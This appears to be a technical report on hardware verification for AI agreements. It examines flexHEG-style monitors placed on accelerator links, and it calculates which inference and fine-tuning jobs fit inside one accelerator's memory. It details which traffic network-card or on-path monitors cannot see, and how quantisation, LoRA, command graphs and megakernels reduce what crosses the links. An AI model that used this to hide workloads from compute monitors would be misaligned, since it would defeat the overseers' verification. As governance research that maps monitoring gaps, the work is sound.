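# AI workloads that fit inside a single accelerator and what a monitor on its links can see of them

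## Accelerators, their memory and the proposal to monitor their links

AI accelerators are chips that carry out the large matrix multiplications that make up modern AI models. Most of those in use are graphics processors (GPUs) designed by Nvidia; AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei have competing designs. Frontier developers need many of these chips and very few companies can make them, so people who work on AI governance see the hardware as a good place to check what developers are doing. One group of proposals would put a trusted device on the links that carry data into and out of an accelerator. The device would read the data and, in the stronger versions, block it.

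Suppose someone copies a language model from a disk into one accelerator and runs it there for a month. A device on the cable records the copy, then the questions going in, the answers coming out, and the short commands that select the chip's next operation. It can't record the arithmetic, or the constant rereading of the model that the arithmetic requires, because both happen inside the chip's package. This raises the question of whether an inspector could use a month of such records to tell a harmless job from a forbidden one.

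Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) observe in *How to Catch a GPU* that the literature on verifying AI agreements does not assess where verification becomes infeasible as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They are fairly unconcerned about chips already under supervision, because each chip has its own monitoring and so a smaller threshold does not by itself weaken the regime. Their regime also includes cameras, inspectors, power measurements and, as a last resort, shutdown. But their argument assumes that an inspector can learn something from monitoring a single chip, which is far from obvious for monitoring on the links.

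### The chip and its connections

A single accelerator is a package containing one or more compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them on a common base. HBM holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and the data the chip is currently working on. Short, dense wiring connects the dies to the memory. In Nvidia's H100, this wiring carries about 3 terabytes a second, more than three times as much as the fastest link out of the package, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025).

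An accelerator gets its work from a host, an ordinary computer with a processor, main memory and disks. A programmer describes the model in a software framework such as PyTorch. The framework breaks the work into kernels, small programs that each do a task such as multiplying two matrices, and Nvidia's driver software turns these into machine instructions. The host then queues the kernels for the accelerator.

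The host and the accelerator usually exchange data over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for plugging devices into a computer. This link carries weights, questions, answers and commands. Accelerators that work together need a faster link, such as Nvidia's NVLink or another maker's equivalent. A network card connects the server to the rest of the cluster over InfiniBand or Ethernet.

Nvidia's NVL72 rack, for example, holds 72 Blackwell-generation accelerators. Each board has two accelerators, a host processor and two network cards. NVLink connects every accelerator to switches elsewhere in the rack, so all 72 can exchange data without using a network card. The network cards connect to a "backend" network that connects the racks to each other. A separate "frontend" network carries internet traffic and stored copies of weights.

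How heavily a job uses these links depends on the kind of job and how many chips share it. Inference means running a finished model. The chip reads the weights from HBM repeatedly and produces an answer a few characters at a time, and very little data has to enter or leave the chip. Training means adjusting the weights by showing the model data, measuring its error and working out which way to change each weight. When thousands of chips train one model, each works on its own share, and they must continually pool their results or they would end up with thousands of different models. Fine-tuning is training that starts from an existing model and uses far less data, often to change the model's behaviour or teach it a speciality.

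Large training runs therefore depend on the network. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters on 16,000 H100s, and chose how to divide the work according to the bandwidth and delay between the chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 chips of a restricted export type, with about half the H100's NVLink bandwidth, and overlapped communication with computation. A fine-tuning run on one chip has no other chips to pool results with, so its corrections to the weights stay in HBM with the weights.

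### The flexHEG proposal

The most developed plan for a monitor on the links is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), had the original idea. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) gave a first full description in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. ARIA then commissioned a three-part study. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options* covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers treaties.

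Rival states might agree to limit some kinds of AI development if each could check that the other complied. But ordinary inspections would expose a state's most valuable technology to its rival, and no inspector exists whom all the major powers would trust with that access. FlexHEG would instead carry out the checks inside the machine, with access to everything there, and release only a conclusion, for instance that a given model took less than a certain amount of computation to train.

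The guarantee processor, a small general-purpose chip with a published design, does the inspecting. In the overview by Petrie and colleagues, it "sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world". It can encrypt outgoing data, sign certificates with a secret key, and prevent the accelerator from running. Its rules are in firmware, which a chosen set of parties could update together, so that no government could tighten or loosen them alone. One version of the scheme would stop any chip that had not been updated for, say, three months.

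The secure enclosure surrounds both chips. A basic version is only tamper-evident, meaning that an inspector can later tell if someone has opened it. A stronger version detects the intrusion as it happens, for example through a fine conductive mesh in the walls whose electrical properties change when it breaks. It then wipes the secret keys and may destroy the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses or, more exotically, by igniting a reactive material on the chip. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

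All of the accelerator's memory lies inside the enclosure. This helps security, since nobody can clip a probe onto the HBM, but it also means the monitor cannot see the traffic between the compute dies and memory, which is the busiest in the system. The designers allow for larger enclosures that hold several accelerators or even a full rack. If the monitor sits only at the outer edge of such an enclosure, it misses the traffic among the chips inside as well.

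A memo published with the interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), describes the interlock as a gate for code, meaning that executable instructions must go through the compliance processor before they reach the accelerator. The 2025 report broadens the term to cover any flexHEG component on the main data path. Petrie and colleagues write in the interim report that the processor would ideally have access to the accelerator's instructions, its input and output data, snapshots of its memory and its usage figures. But accelerator designs are secret and complicated, and whoever controls an accelerator may make it misreport. So they also name a minimum that does not depend on trusting the accelerator: the information that enters or leaves the chip, and the processor's own clock.

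### Why put the monitor on the data path

A monitor on the link needs to know only what enters and leaves the accelerator, so it can treat the chip as a black box. Nvidia does not have to disclose its circuits, and the same monitor can work, with some adaptation, on a Google or Huawei chip. Petrie and Aarne give this as a main benefit of the interlock. Keeping the monitor separate also makes it easier to trust, because outsiders can take apart a separate chip with a published design more easily than a block inside a proprietary accelerator. The drawback is that someone who intercepts accelerators before they are joined to their monitors gets unmonitored accelerators, unless the makers pair the two chips cryptographically.

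Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that building flexHEG into the accelerator itself would take the manufacturer one to four years. It would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older, unmonitored chips to stop mattering for frontier work. A device added to existing hardware could avoid most of this delay. The network card looks like the best candidate because data-centre operators already swap it. Amazon, for example, fits its own cards to its NVL72 systems and uses them in its Nitro security design to keep customers' virtual machines apart.

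For large training runs, the strongest reason to monitor the links is that the flow of data between chips shows which of them belong to one job. Petrie and Aarne write that "each accelerator in isolation may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications". They propose that each interlock attach to outgoing data a record of how much computation went into it. The next interlock would add its own share, so a developer could not pass off one huge run as many small ones. This is a good answer for large runs, but if no data flows between accelerators, the interlock has only the uninformative view of a single chip to work with. Petrie and colleagues list among flexHEG's limitations that it could govern only the frontier of AI.

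An interlock can also hold data back because it sits on the data path. A sensor beside the path can at best report a violation, and an attacker may be able to feed it false readings. But an interlock has to keep up with the link, and designers must upgrade it whenever the links get faster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3 percent of the chip's computing power, compared with about 11 percent for its HBM traffic. This difference helps explain why NVLink is a more attractive place for a monitor than the chip's memory.

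### On every path, or only in the network card

"Interlock" covers two rather different devices in this literature, and much of what follows in later sections depends on which one is meant.

In the full version the interlock is the only way in. All data and all instructions cross it, whether they come from the host, from a neighbouring accelerator or from the network. Such an interlock would see the model arrive in the month-long example, and it would see each command, question and answer, in whatever encoding the operator had chosen. Petrie and Aarne mention several places for it: within the accelerator die, on a small chip next to it, in the HBM stacks, or as a separate relay. (An interlock in the HBM is a special case, because it would sit inside the package and could watch the memory directly. It would also need the memory makers to redesign their product.)

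The other version is installed in the network card and monitors the traffic that passes through it. A training run across many racks sends a great deal of traffic through the card, but a job on one accelerator and its host may send none. If the weights come from a disk in the same server and the user works on that server, the job doesn't need the network. The table compares the two versions for a server in a rack like the NVL72.

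| Traffic | Interlock on every path | Interlock in the network card |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the host's own disk | yes | no |
| Weights from storage elsewhere in the cluster | yes | only if they come through that card |
| Commands from the host | yes | no |
| Questions and answers | yes | only if they come through that card |
| Exchanges with accelerators in the same rack | yes | no |
| Exchanges with accelerators in other racks | yes | yes |
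| Reads and writes between compute dies and HBM | no, unless built into the HBM | no |

A network card can also read an accelerator's HBM through direct memory access, and the flexHEG designers hope to use this to look inside the package. However, an attacker might fake the readings, and Nvidia's current security mode blocks such access by outside devices.

Unfortunately, the device that is easier to build sees less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the same trade-off for network taps, which copy traffic for later inspection. Tapping a chip's connections to its memory or to neighbouring chips would be very difficult. Data rates are lower and specifications more open at the network card, but the reduced visibility may make the tap less useful. Petrie and Aarne's development plan, which they estimate would cost $10 million to $100 million, is built around the network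 card.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would place the monitor further out still, where the data centre connects to the outside world. It would record a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all traffic that passes, and the operator would later have to show which declared jobs produced that traffic. They acknowledge that this would prevent the covert removal of a job's results but would not directly prevent a covert job from running.

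Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, still makes a serious argument for monitoring at the edge of the building. An operator outside has to send instructions in and get answers out, he reasons, so a perfect record at the edge would make every other tap unnecessary. That record would cover a single-package workload as well as a large one. This works only if the building has no other way out, such as radio signals or a person carrying a disk, and if inspectors can account for what they capture.

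### Prototypes

The 2024 memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. The interim report, published the same month as the memo, announced a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, without the full security features. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype took high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power consumption, but it was a sensor beside the data path and therefore not an interlock. An essay from the think tank IFP proposed a three-year programme, costing around $30 million, to develop a mature prototype of the whole system, including the interlock.

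*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility survey, still classes the guarantee-processor approach as "requires R&D". The monitor for the data-centre edge, also published in 2026, is a specification, though its designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Cankaya, in a note last updated in April 2026, lists demonstrations and pilots as work to be done. None of these publications describes a working interlock on an accelerator's main data path, so Petrie and Aarne's goal of deployment at scale by 2027 looks out of reach.

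The enclosure has had more practical attention. A start-up called TamperSec is developing tamper-detecting housings for AI hardware, according to a hiring notice by jonathan h. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented work on making a GPU destroy itself when tampered with.

VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which the company announced in January 2026, encrypts every bus in the rack and the whole NVLink network. Customers want this to protect their models from theft. A third party's monitor on an encrypted link reads only scrambled data unless it takes part in the key exchange. The flexHEG design includes the guarantee processor in that exchange. On Nvidia's hardware, this would require Nvidia's agreement, and a retrofitted black-box monitor would lose some of the independence that made it attractive.

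## Calculating what fits in one package

A job stays off the links only if everything it needs fits in HBM at once. Whether it fits depends on how many gigabytes the package holds and how many bytes the job needs for each of the model's parameters. The calculation requires only a data sheet and the model's dimensions. The calculations below count a gigabyte as a billion bytes, so a billion parameters at one byte each take 1 GB.

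### How much memory a package has

A package's memory capacity is the number of memory stacks times the capacity of each. AMD's MI455X has twelve stacks of 36 GB, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X*, for a total of 432 GB. Nvidia's Rubin has eight stacks, for a total of 288 GB.

The table lists the main accelerators of the last few years. Most of the figures come from Nvidia and AMD data sheets and product pages. The B200 figure is the nominal one in heise online's *Nvidia: Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Vera announced*. The year is when the maker began shipping the chip or plans to begin.

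| Package | Year | HBM | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | Nvidia |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 141 GB | Nvidia |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | up to 192 GB | heise online |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 288 GB | Nvidia |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 288 GB | AMD |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 288 GB | Nvidia |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 432 GB | AMD |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027 or later | about 1 TB announced, now undecided | see below |

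AMD's MI455X has 50% more memory than the top of the range often given for AI accelerators, which is 100 to nearly 300 GB. AMD said in July 2026 that servers built around the chip were in full production and would start shipping by the end of September (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026). Packages with 288 GB are already common. Nvidia puts 72 of them in each Vera Rubin rack, and by December 2026 it was shipping more than 1,000 of those racks a month (Park Ji-eun, iNews24, 2026). That is more than 72,000 packages a month.

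An operator can get less memory than the nominal capacity. Nvidia lists a total of 1.4 TB for its HGX board with eight B200s, or about 175 GB each, and 2.1 TB for the board with eight B300s, or about 260 GB each. Sources disagree about the Rubin version. Nvidia's HGX page gives a total of 2.3 TB, but Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) puts the total at 2.0 TB, which would leave about 250 GB per accelerator and suggests that Nvidia dropped one of the eight memory stacks on each.

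It's unclear how much memory the next generation will have. Nvidia showed Rubin Ultra in March 2026 with 1 TB, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* called it the first AI accelerator with that much. After the supply of HBM tightened, TrendForce's *Rubin Ultra HBM Specs in Flux as Supply Tightens* (2026) described four possible configurations at the end of July, with the choice depending on tests in the second half of the year. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* relayed a report that Nvidia was testing versions with 192 and 256 GB, both with less memory than the Rubin already on sale. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) described the latest reported plan, which uses stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve and so has a third less memory per stack if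 each layer's capacity stays the same.

According to *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026), AMD has also added a chip with less memory, the MI450X. The 1 TB in the table is therefore an upper bound on the next generation, and capacity per package may fall for a while.

### Running a model

Inference needs room for the weights and for the KV cache. The weights are the easy part:

weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

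Developers usually release models with 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. A common 80-layer design, described as a 70-billion-parameter model, has about 70.6 billion parameters, so its weights take about 141 GB. That fills the memory of an H200, leaving no room for the conversation.

The KV cache takes more explaining. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. In every layer, a mechanism called attention compares the current token with all the earlier ones. For each earlier token it needs a key, a list of numbers to compare against, and a value, a list of numbers to carry forward if the comparison succeeds. Computing these again for the whole text at every step would be very wasteful, so the software keeps them in HBM. Each layer has several KV heads, each with its own key and value, and the length of these lists is the head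 dimension. The size of the cache is then

KV cache = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. The example model has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, about a third of a megabyte. A context of 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, takes about 43 GB.

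To reduce the size of the cache, this model shares 8 sets of keys and values among the 64 comparisons it makes per layer. Without the sharing, the cache for the same context would need 344 GB.

The weights and a full context together take about 184 GB. That is too much for an H200 or for a B200 on Nvidia's standard board, but it fits easily in a B300. The context's memory use depends only on the total number of tokens, so the same 43 GB could hold 64 separate conversations of 2,048 tokens each, from different users.

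A data sheet for the H200 provides a check on these formulas. Nvidia (2024) ran Llama 2 70B, which has the dimensions above, on a single H100 with 8 requests at a time and on a single H200 with 32. Each request had about 2,000 tokens of input and 128 of output, so by the formula the caches took about 6 GB on the H100 and 23 GB on the H200. The weights can't have been in 16 bits, because they would have taken 141 GB and the H100 has only 80 GB. At 8 bits they would take about 70 GB, for a total of 76 GB on the H100 and 93 GB on the H200, which fits in each chip's memory.

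### Quantisation

Storing the weights in fewer bits is called quantisation. The software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale. If the weights in a block lie between −0.07 and 0.07, a scale of 0.01 lets the software store each one as a whole number from −7 to 7, which fits in 4 bits. The software stores a weight of 0.034 as 3, and the chip later reads it back as 0.03, an error of 0.004. Such errors partly cancel across billions of weights, and models usually tolerate 8 bits very well and 4 bits fairly well, with more damage below that.

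The scales also take up space. The formats AMD describes for the MI455X use blocks of 16 or 32 numbers. An 8-bit scale for every 16 weights adds half a bit to each, so "4-bit" storage takes about 4.5 bits, or 0.56 bytes, per parameter. The 70-billion-parameter model then needs about 40 GB for its weights.

Older chips also benefit. The H100 and H200 cannot do arithmetic on 4-bit floating-point numbers, but SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* notes that they can serve models whose weights are stored as 4-bit integers. The chip reads the integers from HBM and expands them just before multiplying, which saves memory but not arithmetic.

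Once the weights shrink, the cache may take up more memory than they do. With 4-bit weights and a full 131,072-token context, the example model needs about 83 GB, slightly too much for an H100. Storing the cache in 8 bits reduces the total to about 61 GB, which fits.

Claims about what fits often depend on an unstated number of bits per parameter. Nvidia advertises that models with more than 300 billion parameters can fit entirely in the B300's 288 GB of memory. Such a model needs more than 600 GB at 16 bits per parameter and more than 300 GB at 8 bits, so the claim holds only for formats smaller than 8 bits.

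### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. It takes far more memory than inference because the software must also store the information it uses to calculate each weight's next change.

Most fine-tuning uses an optimiser called Adam. At each step the software computes a gradient g for each weight w, a number that describes how the model's error would change if w increased slightly. Adam doesn't apply the gradient directly. It keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and uses both to set the size of the change. Leaving out some small corrections, the rule with common settings is

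m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

w ← w − learning rate × m / √v

Training has to keep the averages m and v for each weight from one step to the next, usually in 32 bits, or 4 bytes, each. It also usually keeps two copies of each weight, a 16-bit copy for the heavy arithmetic and a 32-bit copy for applying the updates. The 32-bit copy is needed because a single step changes a weight very little. In bfloat16, the most common 16-bit format for training, a change of less than about 0.2 percent is lost to rounding, so a weight could stay the same over many steps.

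Each parameter therefore needs 16 bytes: 2 for the working weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for the 32-bit copy, 4 for m and 4 for v. For the 70-billion-parameter model that is about 1,130 GB, more than even the Rubin Ultra that Nvidia showed in March can hold. At 16 bytes each, 18 billion parameters fill a 288 GB package exactly and leave no room for the training data as it passes through the model, so full fine-tuning by the usual recipe is limited in practice to models somewhere below that size.

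However, an operator who wants to stay inside one package can use less memory per parameter. Keeping m and v in 8 bits each lowers the total from 16 bytes to 10. The operator can also drop the 32-bit copy and round each weight up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that small changes survive on average. That lowers the total to 6 bytes and raises the ceiling for 288 GB to 48 billion parameters. These variants may train less reliably, but a rule that treated 18 billion parameters as a physical limit would not cover them.

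### Activations and recomputation

Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results that each layer computes from the text. The software runs the text forward through the layers, measures the error at the end, and then works backward to compute each layer's gradients. This backward step uses the inputs to each layer's operations from the forward pass, so training has to keep them, while inference can discard most of them.

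The amount stored depends on the length of the text and on the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. The example model has a width of 8,192. A standard layer stores roughly 34 bytes per token for each unit of width, if the attention code avoids saving its full table of comparisons. For a batch of 4,096 tokens and 80 layers, this comes to about 91 GB.

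The operator can avoid most of this memory use. The software can save only the input to each layer, at 2 bytes per unit of width, and discard the rest. During the backward pass, it reruns one layer at a time to recompute the discarded values. The saved inputs take about 5.4 GB and the layer in progress about 1.1 GB, which reduces the total from 91 GB to 6.5 GB. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so repeating the forward pass lengthens training by about a third.

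Recomputation doesn't change how activation memory depends on length. With 32,768 tokens in the batch, the example model needs about 52 GB for activations even with recomputation. A job that fine-tunes on short questions and answers is much easier to fit into one package than one that fine-tunes on whole books.

### How LoRA works

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the model's own weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, and a layer uses such a matrix W by multiplying it with a list of numbers x. LoRA freezes W and adds two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes

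W x + (α / r) B A x

If W is 8,192 × 8,192, then A is r × 8,192 and B is 8,192 × r. The rank r is often between 8 and 64, and α is a constant that scales the addition. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before.

The product B A is as large as W, but it takes far fewer numbers to specify. W has about 67 million entries. At rank 16, A and B together have 262,144, or 0.4 percent as many. However, adding B A can shift the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions. LoRA relies on fine-tuning changes being simple enough to fit within that limit, which is more plausible for a new style or a narrow skill than for a large body of new knowledge.

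The method saves memory because only the entries of A and B need gradients, averages and 32-bit copies. The frozen weights must still be in memory, since the text passes forward through them and the error passes back, but they need only 2 bytes each because they never change. With rank-16 additions to all the large matrices in its layers, the example model has about 207 million trainable parameters. At 16 bytes each, they take 3.3 GB, whereas the gradients, averages and copies in full fine-tuning take nearly 1,000 GB.

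The whole job takes about 151 GB, which fits in a B200: 141 GB for the frozen weights, 3.3 GB for the additions and 6.5 GB for activations. Afterwards the operator can add B A to W, which gives a fine-tuned model of the original size, or keep A and B as a separate file of about 0.4 GB.

Nearly all of what remains is frozen weights, so quantised LoRA stores them in HBM at about 4.5 bits each. To use a matrix, the chip expands it to 16 bits, multiplies, and discards the expanded copy. A and B stay in higher precision. Training 4-bit weights directly would fail because each weight has only 16 possible values, so almost every change would be lost to rounding. A milder form of the same problem is why training needs a 32-bit copy. The frozen weights avoid it because they don't change.

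Quantised LoRA brings the 70-billion-parameter job down to about 50 GB, which fits in an H100 from 2022. The largest current package is the MI455X, which AMD says an operator can split into as many as eight isolated partitions with 54 GB each. In principle, eight people could each fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on short texts in one package at the same time, though with very little memory to spare.

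### The largest model for each memory size

The table gives the largest model, in billions of parameters, whose weights and training state fit in each memory size. Each entry is the capacity divided by the bytes per parameter, rounded down to a whole number. The LoRA columns add 0.05 bytes per parameter for rank-16 matrices.

| HBM | Inference, 16-bit (2 bytes) | Inference, 4-bit (0.56 bytes) | LoRA, 16-bit (2.05 bytes) | Quantised LoRA (0.61 bytes) | Full fine-tuning (16 bytes) |
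|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB | 40 | 142 | 39 | 131 | 5 |
| 141 GB | 70 | 250 | 68 | 231 | 8 |
| 192 GB | 96 | 341 | 93 | 314 | 12 |
| 288 GB | 144 | 512 | 140 | 472 | 18 |
| 432 GB | 216 | 768 | 210 | 708 | 27 |
| 1 TB (Rubin Ultra as first shown) | 500 | 1,777 | 487 | 1,639 | 62 |

These figures are upper limits, because they leave no room for the KV cache or activations. Reserving a fifth of the memory for these would be reasonable for modest contexts. A 288 GB package could then run a model of about 410 billion parameters at 4 bits, fine-tune one of about 380 billion with quantised LoRA, or fully fine-tune one of about 14 billion.

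The fine-tuning method affects the maximum model size more than the chip generation does. Going from an H100 to an MI455X raises the maximum for each method about fivefold, but going from full fine-tuning to quantised LoRA on the same chip raises it about 26-fold. An H100 with quantised LoRA can adapt a larger model than any package on sale can fully fine-tune. An inspector who knows only a package's memory capacity therefore can't say much about the size of the models someone might be modifying in it.

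### Mixture-of-experts models

The parameter counts in the table are total counts, which matters for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for every token. AMD describes these models as having more parameters in total but using only a fraction of them for each token. Developers often advertise both the total and the number used per token, and the smaller number can make a model look easier to fit than it is. The next token may go to different experts, so all of them have to be in memory, and full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes for every parameter in every expert.

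The smaller number determines speed. To write a token for a single user, the chip has to read every weight that the token uses from HBM, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A model with 120 billion parameters stored in 4.5 bits each takes up about 68 GB and fits in an H100, which reads its memory at 3.35 TB a second according to Nvidia. If every token uses all the parameters, the chip can write at most about 50 tokens a second. If each token uses only 5 billion of them, the limit is nearly 1,200, though the model takes up the same space. Neither limit counts the KV cache, and real speeds are lower.

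The largest open-weight models are still too big for most packages in the table. A trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2.5 needs about 560 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter, which only the 1 TB Rubin Ultra can hold. At 3 bits it would need 375 GB and would just fit in an MI455X, with some loss of quality.

### What the estimates omit

Several smaller items also need memory. The driver, the framework and their temporary buffers take some, and gaps between stored blocks waste more. During training, the final layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary at every position in the text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, these scores take about 2 GB at 32 bits each. A package may hold slightly more than these sums assume, because memory makers often count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, about 7 percent more than a billion.

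The KV cache formula describes ordinary attention. Some newer models compress the keys and values or limit most layers to recent tokens, and their caches can be many times smaller. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own scored attempts at tasks. Running it in one package takes more memory than the fine-tuning estimates suggest, because generating the attempts requires a KV cache in addition to the training state.

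A job that fits in one package also won't necessarily finish in a reasonable time. A package may have room to train an 18-billion-parameter model from scratch but need far too many years to do it.

Finally, the estimates assume that the whole job stays in HBM. An operator can move part of it, such as Adam's averages, into the host's main memory and fetch it when needed. This raises every ceiling in the table, but the data then has to cross a link each time it moves.

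## What crosses the links while a single-package workload runs

A link monitor records the weights of a single-package workload as they load, but little bulk data crosses the links after that. The links still carry some traffic while the workload runs, because the host has to send the accelerator commands and text has to go in and come out. What a monitor can learn after the load depends on the size and content of this traffic.

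An H100's memory is much faster than its links. Its HBM moves roughly 3 TB a second, while Petrie and Aarne put its NVLink connection at 900 GB a second and its PCIe connection at 128 GB a second. Both link figures add the two directions together, so a copy from the host into the chip over PCIe gets at most about 64 GB a second.

### One inference job, step by step

In this example, the same 70-billion-parameter model, with 80 layers and 16 bits per parameter, runs on a B300 with 288 GB of HBM. One user sends a 2,000-token question and waits for the answer.

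The weights go in first. Copying all 141 GB from the host's main memory takes about 2.2 seconds at 64 GB a second. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a measured 51.6 GB a second on a B200, which would make it 2.7 seconds. Loading from a disk usually takes longer, because most disks are slower than the link. A monitor on every path can record the whole model at this point, and could compare it with published open-weight models if the operator hasn't encrypted it. A monitor in the network card misses even the load if the weights come from the server's own disk.

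The host then looks up the number of each token in the question in the model's vocabulary and sends these numbers to the chip at 4 bytes each, so the whole question takes 8 KB. The chip processes the question in a few large pieces and fills the KV cache, which stays in HBM.

To generate each token of the answer, the compute dies then read nearly all of the 141 GB of weights from HBM, plus the cache. The B300's memory delivers about 8 TB a second, so this takes about 18 milliseconds and the user gets at most 57 tokens a second. Only the number of the chosen token leaves the package, another 4 bytes, while the traffic inside the package is about 35 billion times larger.

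Real speeds are lower than this limit. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, found that four H100s running a 70-billion-parameter model used only 32 percent of their peak memory bandwidth. The output can also be larger than 4 bytes per token. Software that chooses the next token on the host needs the chip's score for every token in the vocabulary, which comes to about 512 KB per token for a vocabulary of 128,000. And if the user is on the internet, the server wraps each token in its own message. Cankaya and colleagues put this packaging at about 200 bytes per token, so a monitor at the edge of the data centre records about fifty times as many bytes as the answer contains.

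*Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry* (Panigrahy, Kota and colleagues, 2026) reports a small-scale check of the memory side of this account. Counters in an accelerator's cache were sampled every 10 milliseconds while it ran Mistral 7B, a model of about 7 billion parameters. The accelerator read 14.46 GB for each token it generated, close to the 14.44 GB predicted from the sizes of the weights and the cache. Once the model had loaded, the counter for explicit copies stayed at zero, though a few bytes per token would hardly register on it. The GB10 is unusual because its accelerator has no memory of its own and shares the host processor's. All of these reads therefore cross the link between the two, and on chips that share memory this way a host link is harder to distinguish from a memory link. On an ordinary accelerator the same reads stay inside the package.

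### Command traffic

In ordinary serving software, the host takes back control after every token, as Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues describe in *Blink* (2026). The host removes finished requests, admits new ones, decides where in HBM the cache should grow, and launches the next step.

In *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) recorded the commands that Nvidia's driver sends to the accelerator. They modified the open-source part of the driver so that it paused a program whenever the program notified the accelerator of new work, and then read the waiting commands. On their A40, an older Nvidia card, the driver writes the commands to a buffer in host memory, writes an 8-byte pointer to them into the accelerator's memory, and then writes to a register called the doorbell. The accelerator fetches the commands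 over PCIe and writes a value to an agreed address when it has finished.

A monitor on the PCIe link can see all of this, but the data isn't always separate from the commands. For copies smaller than 24 KiB, the driver puts the data inside the command. A question of up to about 6,000 tokens would therefore travel in the command stream, and a monitor would have to decode the commands to find it.

Asad and Grunseid estimate that vLLM, a widely used serving program, submits work to the accelerator about 185 times per step when it runs a 9-billion-parameter model. They derived this number from a slowdown and say it matches the number of pieces vLLM divides the step into. Yan and colleagues found that the smallest launch they tested took about 340 bytes. If every submission is about that size, each step generates about 63 KB of command traffic. A model with 80 layers would probably generate more.

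At 57 steps a second, 63 KB per step comes to 3.6 MB a second, less than a hundredth of a percent of what the link can carry. Over a month, that adds up to about 9 TB, some 65 times the size of the model. So at least with ordinary software, most of the month's traffic comes after the model is loaded, even though the link is almost always nearly empty.

These numbers also cast doubt on one part of the flexHEG plan. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor could log the kernels an accelerator runs, which they roughly estimate at 10 kernels a second and 1 KB each, or 10 KB a second. The 9-billion-parameter model ran about 220 steps a second on a B200, with 185 submissions per step, or about 41,000 submissions a second. Even at 340 bytes each, the log would grow by 14 MB a second, or 1.2 TB a day. The problem looks solvable, because the commands are almost identical from one step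 to the next and would compress very well, but the monitor would have to compress them as fast as they arrive.

### Ways to send fewer commands

Operators already have good reason to cut this traffic, because every launch takes time. The standard method is the command graph, in which the host records a sequence of kernels, uploads it once and then launches the whole sequence with one short command. Yan and colleagues found that launching a graph of 2,000 kernels took 45,476 bytes with version 11.8 of Nvidia's CUDA software and 2,216 bytes, or about one byte per kernel, with version 13.0. Their kernels were all the same simple multiplication, so a real model might need somewhat more. A monitor could still read the sequence if it was present when the host uploaded it, but if it began later it would record only repeated commands to run the sequence.

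A more radical method is to merge the kernels. *AutoMegaKernel* by Jaber and Jaber (2026) describes a tool that compiles a model with the common Llama architecture into a single kernel, which does all the work for one token in one launch. According to *Understanding GPU Megakernels* (2026), this avoids the overhead of starting each operation separately. With one launch per token, the 70-billion-parameter job might send a few hundred bytes of commands per step.

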